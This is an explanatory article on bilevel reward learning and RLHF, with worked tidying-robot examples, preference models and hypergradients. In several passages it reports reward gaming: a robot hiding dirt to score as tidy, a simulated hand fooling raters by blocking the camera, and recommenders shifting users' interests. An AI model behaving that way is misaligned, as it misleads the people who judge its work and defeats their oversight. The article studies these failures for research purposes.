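# Bilevel reward learning: fitting a reward when the learner's behaviour depends on it

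## Why a reward fitted to fixed data can fail once a learner optimises it

Bilevel reward learning is a group of machine learning methods for choosing a reward function, the numerical score a learner trains on, based on the behaviour that the training will produce. The name comes from bilevel optimisation, the branch of mathematics that studies optimisation problems with another optimisation problem nested inside them. The outer problem is choosing the reward, and the inner problem is training the learner on it. Researchers use the approach to infer what a human demonstrator wanted, design rewards for robots, and fine-tune language models on human preferences.

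### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent, or *learner*, observes the state s of its surroundings, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward that the learner collects, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

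return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so the learned behaviour depends on the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. In reward learning, people instead supply evidence of what they want, and an algorithm fits a reward function to it.

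The evidence may be a set of demonstrations. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, *inverse* reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the inverse method to a 1998 paper by Russell. A designer could instead train the learner to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, but inferring a reward may generalise better. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert shows some routes through a city, and the inverse method is used to find the features those routes share rather than merely to mimic each turn. Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper set out the problem in its usual form, made a similar point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes them as saying that a reward is often "a much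 more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy.

Demonstrations are of little use where people cannot perform the task themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike ours. People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better of the two, taking three to five seconds over the average pair. To turn such choices into a reward one needs a *preference model*, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards over clip A, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

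P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability that a rater prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their summed rewards, so adding the same constant to both sums changes nothing. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.69. Fitting the reward means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(chosen clip preferred to rejected clip). Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points estimates the chance that one player beats another. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

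### Fitting first and training afterwards

The simplest way to use a learned reward is to collect the evidence, fit the reward, and then train a policy on it. For language models, this sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe the standard version in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, have people label which is better, and fit a reward model to the labels. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

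All the labelled answers came from the model before the last stage of training, which then changes the model and the kind of answer the reward model has to score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) observes that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, and that this is where the policy will learn to go. The second point matters more, because an ordinary classifier also makes errors on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing drives its inputs towards those errors. A learner optimising for high scores will find the answers that the reward model scores too highly, provided it can reach them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, such answers involve styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, so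 the reward model has to extrapolate.

Christiano and colleagues saw this failure in the Atari game Pong. They normally gathered comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them only at the start, the fitted reward sometimes captured only part of the game, and the agent optimised that part. It learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

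### A tidying example

The failure is easy to compute in a toy problem with three actions. A household robot chooses once whether to clean a room, hide the dirt, or idle. *Visible tidiness* is how tidy the room would look on camera afterwards, and *true value* is how well the result matches what the designer wants.

| Action | Visible tidiness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hide the dirt | 1.0 | −1 |
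| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward is w times visible tidiness, where w is a single number fitted from comparisons. Suppose the data compare only cleaning with idling, because nobody thought of hiding the dirt. Cleaning earns 0.8w more reward than idling, so the fitted w is positive if people choose cleaning more than half the time. If they choose it 69% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit is w = 1.

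It remains to say how the robot reacts to this reward. A *soft response* gives higher-reward actions a higher probability without always taking the best one. In a one-step problem like this it has the form

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b and τ is the *temperature*. The formula follows from a small optimisation. Let the learner maximise its expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of 1, gives log π(a) = r(a)/τ + constant, and exponentiating gives the soft response. Language-model training usually penalises distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. For that case Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*,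 state the corresponding relation: reward equals τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant, so the learner multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(a)/τ) and rescales. With a reference policy that picks all three actions equally often, the two versions agree.

A low temperature stands for a learner that optimises hard. At w = 1 the robot behaves as follows.

| Temperature | Clean | Hide | Idle | Mean learned reward | Mean true value |
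|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (near-random choice) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.168 | 0.757 | −0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.976 | −0.762 |

The learned reward rises down the table while the true value falls, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*. This happens because the robot hides the dirt to raise its score, which is called *reward gaming*. The data contained no errors, and better data of the same kind would make the problem worse. The soft response depends on w and τ only through their ratio w/τ, so a larger w acts like a lower temperature. If raters chose cleaning over idling 99 times in 100, the fit would give w = 5.74, and the robot would hide the dirt with probability 0.757 even at temperature 1.

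### Why more data need not help

Ackermann and colleagues make the argument general by considering two sets of reward parameters, one that best fits an unlimited supply of comparisons from the starting policy and one that best fits comparisons from the current policy. On the current policy's behaviour, the first set can fit no better than the second, and the two typically match only at the first training step. Training on the first set therefore need not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited labels and training. The argument assumes that the family of rewards being fitted does not contain the true human reward. If it did, and the data covered every behaviour, the same parameters would fit best for every policy.

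The tidying example meets the condition because a positive w ranks hiding first and a negative w ranks idling first, so no w ranks cleaning first. The best fit then depends on which pairs people see. It is positive if they compare cleaning with idling, but negative if they compare cleaning with hiding and know where the dirt went. A large neural reward model can express far more than one number can, so it is harder to say how much this defect affects it. Casper and colleagues think the misfit is fundamental, because human judgements depend on context missing from the labelled examples and a single reward has to represent people who disagree.

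A second kind of failure can look much the same. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it seemed to be grasping the object. The raters saw this behaviour and approved of it, so fresh comparisons would have confirmed the mistake. The same would happen in the tidying example if people saw only a photograph of the finished room. Casper and colleagues therefore class the shift in data as tractable within RLHF and the misleading of human judges as a fundamental limit. This distinction affects how much one can expect of any method that works by keeping the data up to date.

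Two well-established methods can limit the shift. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy keeps a language model near the answers that people labelled, but also limits how much it can improve. Designers can also repeat a cycle, as Christiano and colleagues did, in which the policy produces new clips, people compare them, and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons so far. Comparisons of the policy's current behaviour are called *on-policy data*. Labels cost money, and Casper and colleagues point out that the interval between rounds is hard to set, because short intervals waste information in the labels and long ones let the policy move into regions where the reward is unreliable.

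Even with alternation, each refit treats the latest batch of clips as given, although the previous reward influenced those clips and the reward now being fitted will influence the next batch. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), a framework for aligning policies with human feedback, argues that by ignoring this dependence the standard procedure optimises the wrong objective for the reward. *SAIL* (2024), a method for language models, makes the same criticism of online RLHF. Both propose including the dependence in the optimisation problem.

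### The bilevel problem

Let w now stand for all the parameters of the reward, which may be one number or the weights of a large network. The general problem is

maximise F(w, π) over w, subject to π ∈ Π(w),

where Π(w) is the set of policies π that maximise J(w, π).

The designer chooses the reward parameters w that maximise F, given that the policy in F is one a learner would reach by maximising its own objective J under the same parameters. The first line is the *upper level* and the second is the *lower level*. J is typically the expected return under the reward r(s, a; w), perhaps with an entropy term, and the resulting policy is the learner's *response*. Either level may have further constraints. But in the fit-first sequence, the upper objective contains a fixed dataset and no π, so the designer chooses w before knowing how the learner will respond to it.

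Reward learning has the form of a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers see it and react in their own interest. The designer is the leader, the reward is the commitment, and the learner is the follower. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm commits to a quantity before its rivals choose theirs. The first firm has to work out how its rivals will react before it commits. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives an example closer to reward design, in which a government wants less fertiliser in the rivers and pays farmers who keep their use within a set range. The government controls only the payment, so whether a payment is good depends on how much fertiliser farmers use in response.

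The formulation first requires a choice of F, the standard for judging the reward. For RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues use the probability that the preference model assigns to people's choices among behaviours that the trained policy produces. Shen and colleagues also treat reward shaping, where the original task has a reward that is too sparse to learn from. There F is the return on the original task, and w describes an easier reward for the learner to train on. These standards differ because a reward can predict human choices well and still be a poor one to train on.

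The user must also specify how the learner responds. A perfect optimiser always takes a best action, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies with the "best response" of game theory. With w = 0, all three tidying actions earn the same reward, so the problem has no definite answer until someone specifies which one the robot takes. Pujara and Sinha describe two conventions for breaking such ties. The optimistic convention assumes the tied response that is best for the leader, so the robot cleans and the true value is 1. The pessimistic convention assumes the worst, so the robot hides the dirt and the true value is −1. Under the optimistic convention, a reward of zero everywhere would be the ideal reward for this robot, which is a good reason to distrust that convention here. The soft response needs no tie-breaking convention because it is unique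 at any temperature above zero. At w = 0 it takes each action with probability one third, which gives a mean value of 0.

Pujara and Sinha note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the functions are linear, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In reward learning, evaluating F for a single w may also take a whole training run. Some methods therefore calculate how the learner's response changes with w and use that derivative to update w. Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty to F for any policy that falls short of the learner's optimum, then adjust reward and policy together. For language models, *SAIL* treats the full bilevel problem as too computationally demanding to solve directly and looks for an equivalent that needs less computation.

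## Choosing the objective by which the reward is judged

The upper-level objective F determines what counts as a good reward, and researchers have used four main kinds. F can measure how closely the trained policy matches an expert's demonstrations, or how well the reward predicts people's choices between behaviours the policy produces. It can also measure the policy's performance on a task whose reward the designer already trusts, or the policy's value to the designer minus the cost of incentives. These objectives require different evidence and can select different rewards for the same learner. In the formulas below, π_w is the learner's response to the reward parameters w.

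### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning can judge a reward by the probability that the resulting policy gives to an expert's recorded actions:

F(w) = Σ log π_w(a | s), summed over the demonstrated states s and actions a.

The demonstrations stay the same when w changes, so w affects F only through the policy. This objective suits tasks that an expert can perform well but cannot easily describe. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that it depends heavily on good demonstrations, which can be expensive or hard to obtain.

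Comparisons are the natural choice where people can recognise good behaviour but not produce it. In *PARL*, the framework of Chakraborty and colleagues, both clips in a comparison come from the policy that the reward produces. Let y be 1 if a person prefers clip A and 0 if they prefer clip B, and let p_w be the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. The objective is then

F(w) = E[y log p_w + (1 − y) log(1 − p_w)], with A and B drawn from π_w.

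This objective is the log-likelihood of ordinary reward fitting, except that w now determines both the predictions and, through the policy, which clips people see. Collecting the evidence takes a lot of work, because people have to label new clips whenever the policy changes much.

### Return under a trusted task reward

Sometimes the designer already has a good measure of success, but a learner trained directly on that measure does badly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, called the search for a better training reward the *optimal reward problem*. They were developing an idea that Singh, Lewis and Barto had put forward in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Their model was evolution, in which reproductive success judges an animal's whole life but the animal learns from nearer rewards such as food or play. In the notation used here,

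F(w) = E[fitness(h)],

where h is the full history of a learner that trains on reward w in a randomly drawn environment. The search includes the reward that simply pays out fitness as it accrues. The best reward in the search therefore never does worse than that one in expected fitness, and may do better.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. Fitness was the amount eaten, and they tried 54,000 reward functions. The best ones gave a hungry animal more reward when a box was half open than in any other hungry state, although opening a box does not itself feed the animal. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of the animal's life. Animals with the best reward practised opening boxes anyway and were ready when the food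 arrived. Some other rewards led animals to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those animals ate less, so one could not tell from box-opening alone which reward was better.

The benefit depends on the learner's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors while planning a fixed number of steps ahead. An extra reward for actions the bird had not taken recently made its exploration more systematic, which helped most at intermediate planning depths. At depth zero the bird acted randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more it could always plan a route to the worm, and no reward could beat the designer's own. A second bird planned without a depth limit but could not see distant worms. With the designer's reward it ate about 0.00001 worms per step, fewer than a bird acting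 at random (0.006). The best internal reward raised this to 0.0745. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the advantage disappears for an unlimited learner, so the case for this objective should weaken as learners improve.

Later work made the search more efficient and changed what counts as the learner's response. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), an early gradient method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) extended the approach to agents without a model of their environment. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), F covers a learner's whole lifetime, which may include many attempts at a task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. In one worked example,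 the reward penalises only the worst action until the learner drops it, then penalises the next worst as well. Reward shaping, which Shen and colleagues treat as a bilevel problem, belongs to the same family. All of these methods assume that someone can already measure success, which the designer cannot do when the aim is to learn what people want.

### Utility net of payments

The fourth objective applies when the learner has a reward of its own and the designer can only add to it, at a cost:

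F(w) = V(π_w) − λC(w), where the learner's reward is r₀(s, a) + w(s, a).

Here V is the policy's value to the designer, C is the cost of the payments w, and λ is the weight on that cost. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) uses this form for one leader who pays several independent followers. The designer must be able to write V down and must know what the followers already want. The cost need not be money. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a designer moves the goal in a robot's maze to a more convenient place and bears a cost that grows with the distance moved.

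Suppose the tidying robot's own reward is for visible tidiness, and the designer can detect real cleaning and add a bonus for it. If the robot always takes the best action, a bonus of 0.2 makes cleaning and hiding equally rewarding. Wei and colleagues adopt the optimistic convention for ties, so 0.2 is enough. Under the pessimistic convention, the bonus would have to be slightly more than 0.2, and no exact optimum would exist because the designer could always do better with a smaller bonus that was still above 0.2.

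### Four rewards for one robot

The table shows what each objective selects when the tidying robot gives a soft response at temperature 1. The demonstrator always cleans. The raters see only photographs of the finished room, and their choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model with w = 1. The trusted task reward is the true value. The cost of a payment is its size, with λ = 0.1.

| Objective | Selected reward | Clean | Hide | Idle | Mean true value |
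|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | w = 1.39 | 0.377 | 0.498 | 0.125 | −0.121 |
| On-policy comparisons | w = 0.76 | 0.369 | 0.430 | 0.201 | −0.061 |
| Trusted task reward | w = −1.63 | 0.185 | 0.133 | 0.682 | 0.051 |
| True value net of payments | w = 1, plus 3.24 for cleaning | 0.938 | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.893 |

Payment works best because it is the only objective that lets the reward depend on the cleaning itself. With the other three, the designer can only adjust the weight on visible tidiness, so even a designer who knows the true value can get little better than a robot that mostly idles.

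In the comparison case, the raters' choices fit w = 1 perfectly, so ordinary fitting would return w = 1 from any large set of pairs that includes different actions. The on-policy objective selects 0.76 instead because of its gradient.

### The two parts of PARL's gradient

Chakraborty and colleagues object that standard RLHF treats the comparisons as fixed each time it refits the reward. They correct this by including the comparisons' dependence on w when they differentiate F.

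Write f_w for the log-likelihood of one labelled comparison and ρ_w for the probability of drawing that comparison. Then F(w) = Σ f_w ρ_w, where the sum runs over all possible comparisons and labels. The product rule gives

∇F = Σ ρ_w ∇f_w + Σ f_w ∇ρ_w.

Since ∇ρ_w = ρ_w ∇log ρ_w, both sums are averages over comparisons drawn from the current policy:

∇F = E[∇f_w] + E[f_w ∇log ρ_w].

The first part, the *fit term*, is the gradient that ordinary reward fitting uses. With R_w(A) for the total reward of clip A, it works out as

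E[∇f_w] = E[(y − p_w)(∇R_w(A) − ∇R_w(B))].

It raises the reward of a clip that people choose more often than the model predicts, and is zero when the predicted probabilities are right.

The second part, the *data term*, accounts for how w changes which clips the policy produces. How people judge a given pair and how the environment reacts to an action don't depend on w, so ∇log ρ_w reduces to a sum of ∇log π_w(a | s) over the steps of both clips. Computing this sum requires the derivative of the learner's response, which Chakraborty and colleagues obtain from the condition that the policy is optimal for its reward. The full derivative of F, including this effect through the response, is called the *hypergradient*.

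For the tidying robot at w = 1, the fit term is zero and the data term is −0.015, so F rises as w falls. The terms cancel at w = 0.76, where they are +0.0144 and −0.0144. Lowering w makes the robot idle more often, and the untidy room an idle robot leaves is the easiest to tell from the others in a photograph. Moving from w = 1 to w = 0.76 therefore reduces the prediction loss from 0.6650 to 0.6631. But the robot gets worse by the raters' own standard, as mean visible tidiness drops from 0.757 to 0.725. The true value improves a little, but only because these raters cannot see the hidden dirt.

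### Predictable comparisons and preferred behaviour

The bias is slight in that example, but it can be large enough to reverse the choice between two policies. Suppose one reward setting produces a kitchen robot that sometimes loads the dishwasher badly and sometimes drops the plates. Another produces a robot that always loads it well, with small differences in neatness. For simplicity, suppose each comparison is between the same robot's two outcomes.

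People prefer bad loading to dropped plates 95% of the time, and the neater of the two good jobs 60% of the time. Suppose also that each reward is calibrated on its own robot's behaviour, meaning that it predicts these percentages correctly. The average loss per comparison, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is then

- 95/5 split: −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199
- 60/40 split: −0.60 log 0.60 − 0.40 log 0.40 = 0.673

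F is the negative of the loss, so the objective ranks the plate-dropping robot higher, though people might strongly prefer the other one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the plate-dropping robot's outcomes could have rewards of 0 and 2.94, and the other robot's 5 and 5.41. People would then choose the other robot's worse outcome over the plate-dropping robot's better one 89% of the time. Neither dataset includes such a comparison, because each robot's clips are compared only with each other.

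The data term does useful work as well. If a fraction q of people prefer A, the expected loss on a pair splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q, p_w).

H(q) is the entropy of people's choices, which measures how much they disagree, and KL(q, p_w) is the extra loss from predicting p_w when the correct figure is q. By reducing the extra loss, the data term moves the policy away from behaviour that the reward misjudges. Fitting to a fixed dataset lacks this protection. If raters knew where the dirt had gone, a reward that made the robot hide it would lead to comparisons that contradicted the reward, and F would fall. The entropy part has no such justification, because people's disagreement about two clips does not show that either is bad.

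### Stable and optimal models

The same distinction arises wherever a prediction affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that forecasts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A model w is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(w), the distribution of data that results from using w. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model w′ has a lower loss on D(w′) than w has on D(w).

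In their biased coin example, repeated retraining leads to a different model from minimising a loss that includes the prediction's influence on the coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + wX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εwX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Retraining on data from an old model w_old gives w = μ + εw_old, and repeating this settles at μ/(1 − ε). The squared loss with the influence included is ¼ − 2μw + (1 − 2ε)w², and its minimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε).

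When μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.833, but heads comes up only 76.7% of the time. It overestimates heads but has a lower loss (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, retraining the tidying robot finds w = 1, which is accurate and stable, whereas optimizing the bilevel objective sacrifices some accuracy to make the data easier to predict.

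Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature that never vanishes) and the data do not change too much when the model changes. Without these conditions it can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that a single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally hard to find, and uses random mixtures of models instead. Under mild further conditions, strong convexity also keeps stable models close to optimal ones, but the rewards in current use are mostly neural networks, whose losses are not convex. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) reports that stable models can be far from optimal and adds a regularisation term to make retraining settle at the optimal model. In reward learning, this correction would bring back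 the data term's incentive.

Performative prediction usually treats D(w) as unknown. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes only that the data respond smoothly and does not model the utility of the agents who respond. In bilevel reward learning, the agent that responds is a learner whose objective the designer wrote, so the designer can calculate how the data will change, and an algorithm can use that calculation.

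### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can learn its users' tastes, or it can drive away users whose tastes are hard to predict. It has an incentive to drive users away whenever doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive *hidden* if the training method would not lead the algorithm to act on it, and *revealed* if it would.

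In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them reduces the variance of the other at the next step, which lowers the future loss. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero. Adding population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth of a group of models with copies from the best fifth, could make models fail at high rates by predicting more than 0.5, although the loss function had not changed. The outer loop compared models after their predictions had affected the data, so it could select those that had made the data easier to predict. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with this outer loop changed users' interests sooner and to a greater extent than those trained without it.

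In PARL's terms, a reward learner that uses only the fit term has a hidden incentive to change the data, and the data term makes that incentive explicit. Population-based training finds the benefit of changing the data through selection, whereas the hypergradient calculates it directly. The policy may have a corresponding incentive to influence how the reward is refitted, but that is a separate effect with its own gradient.

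### Replies and remedies

Chakraborty and colleagues could reply that a designer has to judge a reward by the behaviour it produces, and that an algorithm that drops half the gradient no longer optimises the stated objective. They could add that the lower level limits the problem, because the policy still has to maximise a reward that agrees with people's choices on its own behaviour. Their general formulation also allows a penalty on the reward parameters and a utility for F other than the likelihood of comparisons. In their robot experiments, with simulated raters, the full method reached high true returns and learned to open a door where a competing algorithm got stuck.

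The first reply is mathematically correct but doesn't settle whether the likelihood is the right objective. The second reply limits the bias without removing it, since both kitchen robots satisfy the condition. The experiments compare the whole method with other algorithms, so they don't show whether the data term helped or hurt, or by how much.

The simplest remedy is to keep drawing comparisons from the current policy but drop the data term, which engineers call *stopping the gradient* through the data. This amounts to what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent, which takes one step on the current data, lets the data change, and repeats. For the tidying robot, it returns w = 1. It also gives up most of what distinguishes PARL from the alternation that Christiano and colleagues used, because the reward update no longer accounts for how the policy will respond. The incentive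 can return if engineers train several reward models this way and keep the one that best predicts choices among clips from its own policy, because that selection is itself an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it does not benefit from its own changes. This worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

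A designer could instead keep the data term and subtract people's disagreement from the loss. Several people would label each pair, the split in their labels would be used to estimate H(q), and F would include only the remaining loss, KL(q, p_w). A reward would still score worse for sending the policy where its predictions fail, but it would not score better for sending the policy to easy comparisons. For the tidying robot, this again selects w = 1. The method requires more labels per pair, and an entropy estimate from a handful of labels is rough.

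Stopping the gradient or subtracting disagreement would not make F rank the better kitchen robot higher, because both calibrated rewards would be equally acceptable under either change. To tell them apart, F has to measure how much people like the behaviour, for example by counting how often they prefer the trained policy's clips to clips from a fixed reference policy. The second kitchen robot would easily score well on this measure, but so would a tidying robot that hides the dirt, if the raters saw only photographs.

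## Modelling how the learner responds to the reward

A bilevel method also needs a rule for predicting how the learner will respond to a reward, whatever the upper-level objective. Most methods assume that the learner finds an exact optimum, gives a soft response, takes a fixed number of gradient steps, or returns whatever policy a particular training algorithm produces. The choice of rule affects which reward looks best and whether the upper-level objective has a usable derivative.

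To compare the rules, give the tidying robot a sensor that detects hidden dirt, and let the designer subtract a penalty c for it:

r(a) = w × visible tidiness − c × hidden dirt,

where hidden dirt is 1 for hiding and 0 for the other two actions. With w = 1, cleaning earns 0.8, hiding earns 1 − c, and idling earns 0.

### An exact optimum

A robot that always takes the best action hides the dirt if c is below 0.2 and cleans if c is above 0.2. The true value is −1 if it hides the dirt and 1 if it cleans.

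To use this model, the designer only needs to know the learner's objective, not how it learns. The model suits a learner that is strong for the task. But the true value, as a function of c, is flat except for one jump. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so it gives a gradient method no information about which way to move c.

At exactly c = 0.2, cleaning, hiding and any mixture of the two are equally good for the robot. It cleans under the optimistic convention and hides the dirt under the pessimistic one. Game theorists call the first solution a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium and the second a *weak* one.

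Optimisation tends to produce exact ties. The smallest bonus that changes a learner's behaviour leaves it indifferent, as the bonus of 0.2 for cleaning did. A limited budget can also produce a tie, as in an example from *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024). A follower on a small grid can walk to a goal worth 3 or to a goal worth 2. The leader has one unit of reward to place on a square along the route to the smaller goal, and earns 1 if the follower crosses that square. Placing the whole unit there makes both routes worth 3, and placing any less leaves the larger goal ahead. The leader can therefore get 1 from a friendly follower, which breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and nothing from an unfriendly one.

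### Which tie-break an algorithm assumes

Many algorithms assume a friendly follower. Wei and colleagues, for example, replace the lower level with a constraint that the policy must earn as much as the follower's best response, then maximise the leader's objective over payments and policy together. If several policies meet the constraint, the maximisation picks the one that scores highest on the leader's objective. Wei and colleagues consider this reasonable when followers are willing to adopt policies that benefit the leader. It is harder to justify for a reinforcement learner, because the designer's objective does not appear in the learner's updates.

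Assuming the worst is safer but harder to compute. Pujara and Sinha note that the pessimistic version is effectively a three-level problem, because it adds a search over the follower's optima for the one that is worst for the leader. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) writes this search as a constrained max-min problem and treats it only for a restricted class of games. A pessimistic optimum may also not exist, as with the bonus for cleaning. Pujara and Sinha's existence theorem requires, among other things, that the set of best responses never suddenly gains a member as the leader's choice changes. The tidying robot example violates this condition, because cleaning is a best response at c = 0.2 but not at any smaller c.

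A designer can often avoid the question of how the follower breaks ties by choosing a reward that leaves no tie. Wu and colleagues look for a reward with a *margin*, which can change by up to a certain amount in any direction without changing the best response. For the tidying robot, c = 0.3 has a margin of 0.1. They prove that a leader who uses an optimal reward of this kind gets the full optimistic payoff however the follower breaks ties, even if the follower misperceives the reward by less than the margin. Such a reward exists if the leader can reach the best optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget. In the grid example, the leader needs the whole budget just to create the tie, so no margin is possible.

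This can work even when the follower has more than one best response. In a variant of the grid, every route has another that is worth the same to the follower under every reward, so the best response is never unique. The two routes are also worth the same to the leader, so it doesn't matter which one the follower takes.

### Why entropy makes the response unique

The soft response removes ties because its objective includes the policy's entropy as well as the expected reward. Suppose that in a one-step problem two different policies both achieved the maximum. A policy that averaged their action probabilities would have the average of their expected rewards but more than the average of their entropies, because entropy is strictly concave. It would therefore achieve a higher objective than either, so two different policies cannot both be optimal.

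That argument does not carry over directly to tasks with many steps, where the return is not a concave function of the policy. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use an equation for the soft value V(s), the best total of discounted reward and entropy that the learner can expect from state s:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/τ),

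where the sum runs over actions and s′ is the next state. Take two different guesses for V and put each into the right-hand side. The largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Since γ is below 1, two different solutions cannot both satisfy the equation. The one solution fixes the policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the bracketed quantity r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) reviews the same result for any strongly convex regulariser, so entropy is only one of the possible choices.

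The entropy term makes the learner's response unique, but the way it breaks ties depends on how the actions are listed. At c = 0.2 the robot cleans and hides equally often at every temperature, so the mean true value is 0. Suppose hiding the dirt under the rug and hiding it under the bed are listed as separate actions with the same reward, while the room and the reward stay the same. At a low temperature the robot then takes each of the three tied actions a third of the time, and the mean true value falls to −0.33. The designer also needs some idea of the temperature, which may be hard to measure.

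Real policies are usually neural networks, which may be unable to represent the soft response exactly. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, allow for this by bounding how far the network's best policy can differ from the ideal soft one, both in its log-probabilities and in how those log-probabilities change with the reward. The error in their hypergradient is of the same order as these differences, and it disappears if the network can represent every soft response.

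### The gradient of true value

With a soft response, the designer can work out how a small change in the reward affects true value. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, r(a) = Σ wₖφₖ(a), and let V(a) now be the true value of action a. If Z is the denominator of the soft response, then log π(a) = r(a)/τ − log Z, and differentiating with respect to one weight gives

∂ log π(a)/∂wₖ = (φₖ(a) − E[φₖ])/τ,

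where the mean comes from differentiating log Z. An action gains probability if it has more of the feature than the policy's average. Since ∂π = π ∂ log π, the derivative of mean true value is

∂E[V]/∂wₖ = Σ π(a)V(a)(φₖ(a) − E[φₖ])/τ = Cov(V, φₖ)/τ.

So raising a feature's weight helps if, among the actions the learner takes now, those with more of that feature tend to have higher true value.

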